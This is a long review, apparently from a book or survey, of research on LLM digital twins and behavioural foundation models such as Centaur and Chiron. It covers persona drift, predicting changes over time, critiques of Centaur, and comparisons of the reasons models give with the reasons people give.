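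An often-cited early result is that drift becomes significant within eight rounds of conversation. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), that result came from LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model, talking to itself. It does not indicate how soon a current model would drift.

*SPASM* (2026) describes a way to measure drift without disturbing the conversation. Before each turn, the researchers make a separate call to the model with the same persona and conversation so far. They ask a fixed set of questions about the persona and measure how far the answers have moved from those given at the start. This would detect a simulated Ruth who forgot that she had children, but it could miss one who remembered every fact about herself and had become more willing to move for work.

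The subject of a conversation can matter as well as its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of models in their default assistant role as they talked with simulated users for up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their default character in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or concerned the nature of AI. For a twin, moving away from the assistant character could help or hurt, depending on whether it moved toward the person.

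*Point of Order* (2025) comes closer to modeling real individuals because it based its personas on data from civic meetings. It measured how accurately simulated speeches could be attributed to their speakers early and late in a long meeting. With prompting alone, this accuracy changed by an average of 0.128 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.080 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models' later speeches were often easier to attribute, apparently because the growing transcript resembled their training data. But a model can sound more like a particular council member without predicting that member's vote any better.

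Some simulations let personas revise their own descriptions. In *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), 25 invented characters, all played by Claude Haiku 4.5, competed for water and could rewrite the descriptions of their values. In three short runs, between one and five of the 25 did so, and there were more revisions when the program prompted them to reflect more often. In separate runs, about a quarter of the moral rules the characters added were promises not to deceive themselves. The researchers caution that a new self-description doesn't show that a character's actions have changed, and that the new rules may reflect the model's training as an assistant more than the character's experiences.

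None of these studies compares a twin with its human over the same long conversation. That comparison matters because conversations change people too. If an hour with a recruiter would have softened Ruth's refusal, a twin that repeated its first answer throughout would show no drift but would still be wrong about her.

### The same people later

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested predictions across time in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, using a long-running survey of Dutch households. They built twins of 500 people from their answers before 2023 and predicted their answers in 2023. The questions were also new, because the earlier answers came from one-off surveys and the later ones from the household survey's recurring questionnaires.

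With no information about the person, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 percent of answers. With 34 background facts, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 matched between 48.6 and 51.5 percent. Adding a summary of the person's earlier answers and the most relevant of those answers raised this by a little over two points, to between 51.0 and 53.6 percent. The twins did best on questions that most people answered alike and worst for people with unusual patterns of answers. The design can't show how much of the difficulty came from the passage of time and how much from the new questions.

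Zhang and Ma tested sensitivity to time more directly, using a survey that followed the same people through the COVID-19 pandemic. They gave the twins the date of the survey, the state of the pandemic or recent events. The models usually recognized this information, but it barely affected their accuracy. With Gemma 4, for example, accuracy stayed between 78.4 and 78.8 percent. The twins may have failed to infer how events would affect people, or the answers may have depended little on events.

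A simulation's answers can also change when nothing has happened to cause it. When researchers asked people the same questions ten days apart, 8.1 percent of answers moved to the opposite side of the scale. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) put the same questions twice to simulated respondents that did not represent particular people. With a Qwen model, standard personas switched sides in 14.9 to 18.1 percent of cases. With a Gemma model, most types of persona switched less often than people. Before interpreting a change in a twin's answers, a researcher needs to know how often they change when a question is repeated.

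The events that matter most to a person may be divorce, illness or a new job. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Personas Grow?*, put 100 invented personas through 11 such events, using 11 models that included GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each persona took a personality test, read about an event in its life, wrote a reflection on it and took the test again. Scores changed about as often on traits that research has not linked to the event as on traits that it has. When a change was in the expected direction, it was usually smaller than in people. The personas' reactions also varied too little, with a spread a quarter to a third of that in people. A twin with the same fault would predict roughly the same reaction to divorce for someone devastated by it as for someone relieved by it.

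Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with real people in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*. They took 100 people from 15 waves of a British household survey, gave each person's twin a record of that person's life events, and updated a small set of extra weights for each person after every wave. The models were small, with eight or nine billion weights.

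They then compared the overall pattern of changes between waves, such as how many people moved from one answer to another, with the human pattern. On a measure where zero is a perfect match, twins with life histories scored between 0.31 and 0.34, and twins with only a fixed demographic profile scored between 0.35 and 0.39. Life histories helped somewhat, but the score would be the same if the simulation assigned the changes to the wrong people.

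No published study appears to have followed people through a known change in their lives and checked whether each twin predicts how its own person's answers change. Without such a study, we have little reason to trust a twin's prediction of whether Ruth would take the distant job once her children had left home.

### Whether better models will close the gap

Peng and colleagues tested whether better models would improve these results by repeating their 19 studies with GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, and with a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data. None significantly outperformed the original GPT-4.1. The best result came from setting GPT-4.1's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero. This raised the individual signal to 0.232 and accuracy to 75.2 percent. A summary one tenth the length of the full profile worked about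 as well as the full profile. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1, though the survey format may have put Centaur at a disadvantage.

Part of the problem may be that the profiles lack the information needed to predict the new answers. Peng and colleagues gave the same profiles to gradient-boosted decision trees, which also learned from other participants' answers to each new question. Even when the trees were trained on 650 people's answers, the correlation between their predictions and the remaining people's answers stayed below 0.29, though a different method might extract more from the profiles. Twins are useful when nobody has answered the new questions yet. Without seeing any such answers, they ranked people about as well as trees trained on roughly 180 people and were as accurate as trees trained on about 75.

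Newer models have brought some gains, but Claude Opus 5.5 improved Park and colleagues' demographic twins about as much as their more detailed ones. In Zhang and Ma's tests, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16 classic effects and DeepSeek V3.1 reproduced 7, but the newer model was no more accurate about individuals. Because the effects are famous, the improvement might reflect more leakage.

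The newest evidence suggests that the kind of training matters more than general ability. Ye, Huo and colleagues trained Chiron, the model described in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), on questionnaires, personal writing and the results of social science experiments. In November 2026 they compared it with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Across 29 areas of behavior, Chiron correctly predicted 50 percent of individuals' answers, while the general models predicted 39 to 42 percent. In simulated experiments, Chiron misjudged the size of effects by an average of 0.2 standard deviations. The general models' average errors ranged from 1.3 to 3.9 standard deviations, and the stronger models had larger errors.

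Ye and colleagues blame the training that turns a language model into an assistant, because it rewards answers that people find helpful or socially desirable and doesn't reward preserving individual differences. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite supporting evidence from Centaur's developers, whose benchmark showed that such training makes models from several families match human behavior less closely.

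Chiron had an advantage because its training covered 25 of the 29 areas, although with different people. It also did well in the other four, but those were questionnaires on subjects such as personality and career interests, much like the ones it had learned from. They were an easier test than Peng and colleagues' new experiments. The data from those 19 studies are public, so anyone can run the studies on newer models, but future models may be trained on the participants' answers.

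## The Centaur model of human choice and its critics

Researchers have trained several language models on human behavior, including Chiron, which predicted people's answers better than general-purpose models did. The most debated is Centaur. Binz and colleagues published their final account of it, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, in *Nature* in July 2025, and other psychologists soon tested the model themselves. Few doubt that Centaur predicts choices well in the experiments it was trained on, but researchers disagree about how far that success extends and whether it reveals anything about how people choose.

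### From 160 experiments to one model

Centaur is the language model Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned on Psych-101, a dataset of more than ten million human choices. To build the dataset, Binz and colleagues gathered 160 psychology experiments with public records of every choice and rewrote each one by hand. The experiments cover subjects such as gambling, memory, sorting objects into categories and planning several steps ahead.

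Each text records one participant's whole session. A typical text begins with the instructions, which are to choose repeatedly between two slot machines, B and C, and win as many points as possible. It then lists each choice and its result: the participant chose C and lost 8 points, chose B and got nothing, chose B again and won 1 point, and so on.

Binz and colleagues trained only an adapter, a set of extra weights numbering 0.15 percent of Llama's own. A single pass through the data took about five days on one graphics processor. Longer training led to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it becomes worse at predicting new ones.

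To predict a choice, Centaur receives the instructions, the current options and a record of everything the participant has seen and done so far. It then gives a probability for each possible response. Binz and colleagues scored these probabilities by their average *negative log-likelihood*:

score = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>T</sub>) ÷ *T*

Here *T* is the number of choices, and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the participant's choice. Lower scores are better. Guessing between two options scores 0.69, because −ln 0.5 = 0.69. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply, since a choice to which the model gave a probability of 1 percent adds 4.6 to the sum.

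### How much of the individual Centaur captures

Suppose Ruth takes part in an experiment on risk. In one round, she can choose between 3 points for certain and an 80 percent chance of 4 points. The gamble is worth slightly more on average, but she chose the safe option in 18 of the last 20 rounds. Centaur can use that record to predict that she will choose it again. With the same weights, it would make a different prediction for a participant who had usually gambled. In this sense, Centaur models individuals without requiring interviews.

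Binz and colleagues show how much the record can matter in a test on two experiments, one on gambles and one on choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. With the whole session in the prompt, Centaur beat the usual estimate of the best possible score, because that estimate treats each choice separately and leaves out patterns that run through a session. When Centaur predicted each response without the others, it only matched established psychological models, so its whole advantage in these two experiments came from the rest of the session.

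A session contains several kinds of information, however, and Centaur's score doesn't separate them. Ruth's caution may be a lasting trait that would help predict her choices next year. She may also tend to press the same key twice in a row, which would improve Centaur's score today but wouldn't show how she handles risk.

Psych-101 also contains almost nothing else about the participants. Binz and colleagues call the neglect of individual differences a shortcoming and would like future prompts to include age, personality and social background. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces a successor dataset, Psych-201, which includes some of this information. It has 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, with details such as age, nationality and questionnaire answers.

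The comparison also put the established models at a disadvantage, because Binz and colleagues gave each one a single set of parameters for all participants. A model of risky choice would therefore have treated Ruth and a habitual gambler as equally cautious. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that researchers normally fit such models to each person and then test them on that person's remaining choices. A shared set of parameters was a reasonable choice for Binz and colleagues, who wanted to predict people the models had never encountered. But part of Centaur's lead may come from its ability to adjust to each person. For predicting Ruth in particular, the relevant comparison is between Centaur and a simple model fitted to her, which these results don't include.

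### New participants, stories and tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They then tested it on experiments increasingly different from those in its training. The table gives the average negative log-likelihoods.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Established model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
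| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with a third machine | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 percent to what the person did, compared with 57 percent for the established models and 56 percent for Llama. Centaur beat the established model in all but one of the experiments for which Binz and colleagues had such a model.

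In the familiar version of the task, participants choose spaceships that take them to planets in search of treasure. In the new version, they ride magic carpets instead, but the underlying probabilities work the same way.

Adding a third slot machine changes the task itself. Psych-101 includes experiments with two machines and with more than three, but none with exactly three. Centaur's large advantage on this task is partly due to the established model being a weak baseline. That model used parameters from a two-machine task, and its score of 0.98 was not much better than the 1.10 that comes from guessing among three options.

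Logical reasoning departed furthest from the training data, because Binz and colleagues had deliberately left it out. They had no established model to compare with Centaur on this task, since none could carry over anything useful from the other experiments. They also tested Centaur on six more kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games, and it predicted people's responses significantly better than Llama in five of them.

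These results are good evidence that Centaur learned something about people that carries over to new tasks, but they don't show whether it can carry what it learns about one person from one task to another. In every test, the prompt contained the participant's earlier choices in the same experiment. No test used a participant's choices among gambles, for example, to predict how that person would solve logic problems, which is closer to what a digital twin has to do.

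Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, give reason for caution even about new tasks. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 using Centaur's method. On new participants in familiar experiments, model size made little difference. With enough additional weights, a model less than a hundredth the size of Centaur performed as well as their reproduction of Centaur.

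They then tested the models on 18 experiments from Psych-201 that were not in the training data. Eight comparable models had scored between 0.51 and 0.54 on the familiar experiments but scored between 0.79 and 1.03 on the new ones, where the larger models did clearly better. All 14 models beat the best untrained model on familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones. A model can therefore predict familiar experiments about as well as Centaur and still gain little from its training when the experiment is new.

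### A memory for 256 digits

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) were among Centaur's earliest critics. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, they tested it on tasks where human limits are well known. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a *Science* news story reprinted by Kritik Bakis, reports that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. Bowers said it could also be prompted to respond in 1 millisecond in a reaction-time test, which no human could do.

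The memory result is the more informative of the two because Psych-101 includes an experiment on memory for digits. Centaur predicted new participants' responses in that experiment better than the established model did, but it evidently hadn't learned a general limit on human memory that would apply to much longer lists. This is probably because a language model can draw on any part of its prompt, which contains all the digits, when it writes the next word, while a person has to remember them.

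Some of the texts in Psych-101 state how many milliseconds a participant took to respond, and Centaur generates these numbers the same way it generates other text. A response "in 1 millisecond" is therefore an absurd prediction about a participant, not a measurement of the model's speed. Under ordinary conditions, Centaur is informative about human response times. People usually take longer over choices that are hard to predict, and a statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87 percent of the variation in response times, compared with 77 percent for one based on the established models.

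Centaur's predictions failed in both tests, since no participant would have behaved in these ways. The failures arose under unusual conditions, so they don't cast doubt on Centaur's scores for ordinary experiments. But they show that someone who used Centaur to design a new experiment could get impossible results without any warning.

Bowers and colleagues also argue that Centaur was never severely tested. Psychologists design many experiments around one particular effect, such as people's tendency to explore more when they have more time left to use what they learn. A model can miss that effect and still have an excellent average score over thousands of choices, because the effect may change only a few of them. Researchers therefore have to test for the effect directly.

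### Predicting one choice and playing a whole session

Namazova and colleagues looked for such effects by letting Centaur play whole sessions unaided. They started from the premise that a model can predict a person's next choice well without behaving like a person. Their example is a simple rule that predicts people will repeat their last choice.

Suppose Ruth plays two slot machines for 100 rounds. Machine 1 pays out 80 percent of the time and machine 2 pays out 20 percent. After round 50, the odds swap without warning. Ruth plays machine 1 for 55 rounds, realizes something has changed, and plays machine 2 for the remaining 45.

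The rule predicts Ruth's choice in every round from the second onward, and it is wrong only in round 56, when she switches. It is right 98 times out of 99, although it doesn't use the machines' payouts.

If the rule plays the game itself, starting with machine 1, it keeps choosing machine 1 through round 100. It would win 50 times on average, while Ruth would win 77 times on average. A version that repeats the last choice 95 percent of the time would sometimes switch, but it would be no more likely to leave machine 1 after the odds changed than before.

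The rule predicts well only because Ruth's actual choices keep correcting it. After it gets round 56 wrong, her choice goes into the record, and the rule is right again in round 57. When the rule plays alone, it doesn't get these corrections.

Namazova and colleagues gave Centaur three tasks and examined both abilities in each:

- *Slot machines whose odds swap.* Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did but adapted less when playing alone. In some runs it never left the first machine, and in others it seemed to switch at random. Llama's own play adapted in a more natural way.
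- *The horizon task.* Participants choose between two slot machines and know whether they have one free choice or six. People explore more when they have six. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as an established model, but in its own play it showed no such difference.
- *The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test.* Participants have to discover a hidden rule for sorting cards, which changes without notice. This test was not in Centaur's training. An established model was better at both predicting and playing, and Centaur made far more errors than people do, both by clinging to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

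The evidence from the first task is weaker than it looks because Centaur had to predict the choices of a simple learning model, not of people. The results therefore show that Centaur played differently from that model, but people might differ from it too.

The result for the horizon task conflicts with one from Binz and colleagues, who had also let Centaur play alone. They found that it won about as many points as people did (54.1 on average, compared with 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. The teams may disagree partly because they measured different things. Binz and colleagues compared total points and an overall tendency to seek information, whereas Namazova and colleagues tracked how often Centaur chose the better machine as the number of remaining choices fell. Centaur could match people on the first two measures and still not show the effect that the task was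 designed to reveal, an adjustment to the number of choices left.

Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur's runs on another task covered the same range of strategies as people's. Some runs relied on planning, some on repeating rewarded choices, and some on both. This range is realistic for a population, but it doesn't show that Centaur would reproduce Ruth's strategy if it played in her place.

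Namazova and colleagues criticize how Centaur behaves, not the fact that it works differently from a mind. They compare an ideal simulator of participants to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins without modeling how proteins fold, and they would accept an equally opaque model of people if it behaved realistically. Researchers could therefore address their criticism by building a better model.

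The distinction also matters for digital twins. A twin of Ruth that answers one survey question is like the rule predicting her next choice, because everything in its prompt about her is real. But if the twin negotiates her salary over 20 messages, it has to build on its own earlier replies. High accuracy on survey questions is therefore weak evidence that the twin would negotiate as she would.

### Taking away the instructions

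Other critics asked which parts of the text Centaur's predictions depend on. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage over established models comes from patterns in the sequence of choices. In some cases, Centaur beat those models even when the prompt contained no task. In other cases, it did worse than them when the prompt left out the earlier choices.

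Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and changed the prompts in three ways. In one task, participants see trees with different amounts of leaves and branches and decide whether to plant each one in a garden.

| Change to the prompt | What remained | Tasks on which Centaur still beat the established model |
|---|---|---|
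| Remove the instructions | Descriptions of the trees, the choices and the points | 4 of 4 |
| Replace them with an order always to answer J | The same descriptions, after a misleading instruction | 4 of 4 |
| Remove everything except the choices | A list of the keys pressed | 2 of 4 |

Liu and Ding argue that Centaur would have answered J every time if it had followed the misleading instruction. Because it didn't, they conclude that it doesn't really understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

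That argument does not account for the fact that Centaur was trained to predict what participants do, not to obey instructions. If the record shows that a participant told always to press J has been pressing both keys for 50 rounds, the sensible prediction is that they will keep pressing both. Removing the instructions is not decisive either, because the task is fairly easy to work out from a text in which the participant rejected a tree, got nothing and would have earned 50 points by accepting it.

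The list of keys is the strongest evidence, because Centaur cannot work out the task from it. Centaur still beat established models on two tasks, which shows how much can be predicted from habits of responding alone. The result also counts against the established models, which were built to explain those tasks but did worse than a model given no information about them.

But Centaur did significantly better with the original prompt than with any of the altered ones, so the rest of the text contributed to its performance. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute made this point in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, adding that four tasks are too few to refute the whole approach. He still thought Liu and Ding had done enough "to shift the burden of proof." Ding said they did not mean to deny Centaur's value.

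Oh and Gobet ran a broader test on their own smaller models, using about 30 experiments. They divided each prompt into the instructions, what the participant saw, the results of each choice, and the choices themselves. In one version, they kept the layout of the text but substituted generic placeholders for what participants saw and the results they got. By their measure, this wiped out 75.7 percent of what the models had learned, and it made the models' predictions worse than chance. If the models had relied only on the sequence of choices, the placeholders would have made little difference. Some of the damage may have occurred because the altered text resembled nothing in the training data.

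They also shuffled the order of past rounds. This had no effect in a task where each round was independent, but it did in a task where later rounds depended on earlier responses. A model that simply continued a pattern of key presses should have been sensitive to order in both tasks.

These studies suggest that models like Centaur use the content of the task and also exploit habits in people's responses, to a degree that varies by task. Such habits help predict a person's next response in the same session, but not what the person will do in a different situation.

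### Behavior without cognition

*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that Centaur is a step toward a unified model of behavior without cognition, because it doesn't propose any mechanism by which people think. This objection would apply even if Centaur passed every test so far.

Critics contrast Centaur with cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar, computer models that specify the parts of a mind, such as its memory and its rules for action, and use the same parts for every task. The way these parts work limits the behavior the model can produce. No serious theory of memory, for example, allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones. Centaur has no such restriction, and if its training data had come from creatures with that kind of memory, it would probably have learned to predict them just as well. Its success with human data therefore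 does little to explain why human memory works as it does.

The title of *Not Even Wrong* refers to a related problem. When a theory makes a bad prediction, scientists learn that part of it needs to change. If Centaur made a bad prediction, the fault could lie in the training data, the training method, the network's design or any of its 70 billion weights, and none of these corresponds to a claim about the mind.

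Orr and colleagues also question whether Centaur takes part in the experiments. In one experiment, people saw colors on a screen and had to press a button for one color but not for another. Centaur instead receives a sentence naming the color. Nobody has tested whether people given the same text would respond as the original participants did, so it is unclear whether the two versions require the same mental processes.

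The same group takes this further in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026). They imagine a demon that can describe any task perfectly, including the procedure used to carry it out. The demon compares Centaur's 160 experiments in pairs and finds, in all 12,720 comparisons, that the two tasks are the same. Centaur always reads the beginning of a story about someone in an experiment and predicts how it continues, and only the story differs. On this view, Centaur's range is an illusion created by translating every experiment into text.

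The description is accurate, and it also fits digital twins, since a twin continues a text about Ruth. But the conclusion depends on how closely the demon looks. A computer repeats the same basic cycle of fetching and carrying out an instruction whether it is playing chess or calculating taxes, but the two programs are different. Centaur might likewise perform different computations for a memory task and a gambling task while producing each word by the same overall procedure. Whether it does depends on its internal workings, and the demon's argument doesn't settle the question.

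Perfect predictions would remove the failures that Namazova and colleagues found, but Centaur would still lack a mechanism. Bowers makes the same objection, comparing Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analog clock that show the same time. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* similarly faults Binz and colleagues for treating human-like performance as sufficient.

These objections matter little to someone who only wants forecasts. Orr and colleagues themselves recommend developing Centaur as a predictive tool for purposes such as tailoring help to individuals in medicine or after a disaster, but only in stable settings where errors are not dangerous.

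### Using a strong predictor to improve a theory

Binz largely accepts the point about explanation. When The New York Times (2025) raised the criticism that Centaur offers no new theory of the mind, he replied that it "doesn't really do that yet, at least not out of the box." He proposes using Centaur as a benchmark for theories. If it predicts people's choices much better than a theory does, the theory must be missing something predictable.

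Binz and colleagues demonstrated this using an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts had rated each product good or bad, and participants knew that the experts were right 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent of the time. The researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation of the participants' behavior. The generated explanation was that people choose the product with more good ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert.

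The researchers turned this suggestion into a formula. It scored 181.7 (lower is better), which beat the three explanations from the original study, but Centaur scored 72.5. They then examined the ten choices where Centaur most outperformed the formula. In all ten, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert favored it. This procedure, called *scientific regret minimization*, uses a strong predictor to separate a theory's real failures from random choices that no theory could predict.

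The researchers concluded that people don't switch from one rule to the other but combine them. In their revised formula, each good rating is worth

σ × *t* + (1 − σ) × 1

where *t* is 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.125, from the most to the least reliable expert. The number σ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, a person simply counts good ratings. At 1, the most reliable expert who prefers one product decides the matter.

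If the first and fourth experts like product A, and the second, third and fourth like product B, the ratings add up to 2 − 0.875σ for A and 3 − 2.125σ for B. A has the higher total only if σ is greater than 0.8. The earlier formula would always favor B, because it has three good ratings to A's two.

The revised formula scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and anyone can read it. It also models individuals better than Centaur in one respect, because Binz and colleagues fitted σ separately for each participant. Each person's σ describes how much they defer to the best expert and could be used to predict their choices in a later session. But the researchers revised the formula after looking at the same data they then scored it on, so it still needs to be tested on new choices.

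Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*. Jagadish had helped build Centaur, and Strittmatter had co-written the critique by Namazova and colleagues. Their system starts with two theories of how people choose between products. An AI agent designs experiments for which the two theories predict different answers, and Centaur answers in place of human participants. The system then keeps the theory that fits the answers better and rewrites the other one. After 25 rounds, the researchers tested the final two theories on ten experiments with real people.

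The better of the two holds that people consider a product's features in order of reliability, choosing at once if one difference stands out and otherwise weighing all the features together. Its predictions of how many people would choose each product were typically off by about 14 percentage points, compared with 33 and 40 for the two starting theories. Theories that the same system had developed with human participants were off by about 13 points, but they had the advantage of being derived from the experiments used in the test.

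The starting theories were easy to beat, because both ignore the size of the differences between products. Still, the result answers part of the criticism, because a theory found without new human data described people and not just Centaur. Jagadish and colleagues argue that this can work with an imperfect simulator, because Centaur only has to correctly reproduce the differences that decide between two theories.

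Jagadish and colleagues also chose favorable conditions. The task closely resembled one Centaur was trained on, participants received no feedback, and each choice was independent of the last, so the weaknesses Namazova and colleagues found could not arise. Jagadish and colleagues recommend switching to human participants once the competing theories make similar predictions or the experiments move away from Centaur's training data.

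## Comparing the model's reasons with the person's reasons

Centaur predicts which key a participant will press but gives no reason. A twin built from a conversational model can explain every answer, so researchers can ask the person for an explanation too and compare the two. The comparison can reveal differences that a count of correct answers misses. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, chose between AI-written answers and agreed with people's preferences about equally often. But o3-mini's reasons matched people's almost 50 percent less than o3's did. In one case, people and o3 checked whether an answer had kept to a word limit, while o3-mini accepted the answer's statement that it had.

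That comparison concerned human judgment in general. Few studies have scored a model's reasons against those of particular individuals, and they differ in how much information the models had about each person.

### Why a shopper turns down a sunscreen

In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) showed 94 Indian women descriptions of three sunscreens. The first used plant ingredients from Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine, and cost 499 rupees. The second was a dermatologist's formula for 699 rupees, and the third was a prestige Korean product for 1,299 rupees. Each woman rated from 1 to 5 how likely she was to buy each sunscreen and wrote down why.

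Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, then coded each explanation for seven considerations without seeing the ratings: price, trust in the evidence, natural ingredients, premium or Korean appeal, suitability for Indian skin and climate, comfort in daily use, and safety. They coded a consideration +1 if the woman gave it as a reason to buy, −1 if she gave it as a reason not to, and 0 if she didn't use it as a reason. A woman who wrote that a sunscreen left no white residue but was too expensive for every day would get +1 for comfort in daily use, −1 for price and 0 for the other five.

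Pandey and Jajoo fitted a formula to predict the ratings and tested it on women whose data they had not used to fit it. When the formula used only facts about the woman and the product, its predictions were off by an average of 0.863 points. Adding the codes for her reasons cut the average error to 0.625 points.

This improvement is weaker evidence about reasons than it looks, because the women explained themselves after giving their ratings. Someone who has just rated a product 2 will mostly write complaints, so her explanation partly repeats her rating. Pandey and Jajoo found that simply counting positive and negative remarks cut the error to 0.593, slightly better than the codes did. Much of the benefit may therefore come from learning whether she liked the product rather than why.

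Pandey and Jajoo then kept the formula fixed and replaced the women's reasons with ones generated by AI models. In one test, an OpenAI model from the GPT-5 family predicted the seven codes directly. It received the product description and the woman's background, personality scores and sunscreen habits, but not her explanation or rating. They ran this test only on 30 difficult cases. In two other tests, Google's Gemma 4 31B wrote survey answers as each woman might, and the researchers extracted codes from those answers. The table shows the average error in the predicted ratings.

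| Reasons entered into the formula | All 282 ratings | 30 difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| The woman's own | 0.625 | 1.278 |
| None (all codes set to 0) | 0.918 | 1.760 |
| Human reasons shuffled among the ratings | 1.001 | 1.853 |
| Predicted directly by the OpenAI model | Not tested | 2.276 |
| From one simulated survey answer | 1.140 | Not tested |
| From simulated skeptical, balanced and enthusiastic answers | 1.013 | Not tested |

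The generated reasons made the predictions worse than having no reasons, and all of them did worse than shuffled human reasons. Wrong reasons do more harm than missing ones because they push a prediction in the wrong direction. If a woman objects to the price but the model lists it as an attraction, the formula raises her predicted rating when it should lower it.

In the most common failure, which Pandey and Jajoo call "concept echoing", the model repeats a product's selling points as if they were the customer's reasons. One woman doubted that the plant ingredients in a sunscreen could protect her skin, so her codes for natural ingredients and trust in the evidence were both −1. A model that reads the product description may list natural ingredients as a reason to buy, because the description presents them that way. A company relying on that answer might advertise the turmeric to a customer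 who wanted proof that the sunscreen works.

The detailed results fit this account. In the difficult cases, the OpenAI model identified 91 percent of the considerations that women gave in favor of a product but only 38 percent of those they gave against one. When it named a consideration that the woman had also mentioned, it was wrong a third of the time about whether that consideration counted for or against the product. About four fifths of the considerations it named did not appear in her explanation. The problem may be smaller than that last figure suggests, since people who write only a sentence or two leave out some of what mattered to them.

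The model also had little information. Pandey and Jajoo trained conventional statistical models to predict the women's reasons from the same background facts, and these predicted most of the codes only modestly well. No simulator could have recovered every reason from such data. However, a lack of information doesn't explain why the model gave so many reasons when its instructions set a limit of two in typical cases.

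Giving the simulator more information improved its ratings more than its reasons. For the last row of the table, Gemma also read what each woman had written about the other two sunscreens. When the researchers converted its answers directly into ratings, the average error was 0.867, about the same as for the formula without reasons. Ratings based on the codes extracted from the same answers had an average error of 1.013. A firm that checked only the direct ratings would not have noticed how poor the reasons were.

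The study covers one product category and 94 people, and both researchers work for the company Kairosity. Its results for generated reasons come only from particular models working from short profiles. A twin built from a two-hour interview might do better, but nobody has run this test with one.

### Solving a problem as a particular researcher would

Published work can supply a much longer record of how someone thinks. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues collected 3,422 first-author papers by 217 AI researchers. They divided each introduction into background, motivation, approach and solution. They sorted each researcher's papers by topic, used the earlier topics as the personal history and kept the most recent topic for testing. The main experiments covered the 100 researchers whose papers human experts had annotated.

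In each test, a model read about a new research problem and had to propose an approach and a solution as that researcher would. The new topic makes it harder to succeed by copying. Suppose a researcher distrusts systems that exploit shortcuts in their data and always begins by asking what a system should achieve. A model could apply this way of thinking to a new problem if it had learned it, but would repeat the researcher's favorite technique if that was all it had learned.

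GPT-5-nano scored the proposals from 1 to 5 on five kinds of consistency with the researcher: basic assumptions, strategy, logic, vocabulary and avoidance of methods the researcher had criticized. The table shows the average of the five scores for two of the models tested.

| What the model received besides the problem | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.09 | 4.18 |
| Two papers by a different researcher | 2.88 | 4.10 |
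| Two papers by the researcher, on earlier topics | 3.12 | 4.22 |
| Two papers by the researcher, on the new topic | 3.58 | 4.40 |
| The motivation and core idea of the actual paper | 3.71 | 4.50 |

Each condition rules out a different explanation for a high score. With no past papers, the model writes as it would for anyone. Giving it a different researcher's papers shows whether it benefits merely from seeing academic writing. Giving it the researcher's other papers on the new topic shows how much a similar subject helps, and giving it the actual paper's core idea provides an estimate of the highest score it could reach.

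Giving GPT-5.1 the researcher's earlier work raised its average score by only 0.04 points over giving it no history, and by 0.12 points over giving it a different researcher's history. GPT-5.1 with the wrong researcher's papers scored well above Llama with the core idea of the right answer. The scores therefore seem to depend more on the general quality of a proposal than on whether it resembles one person's thinking. Some of the test papers may also have been in GPT-5.1's training data, which would raise its score in every condition.

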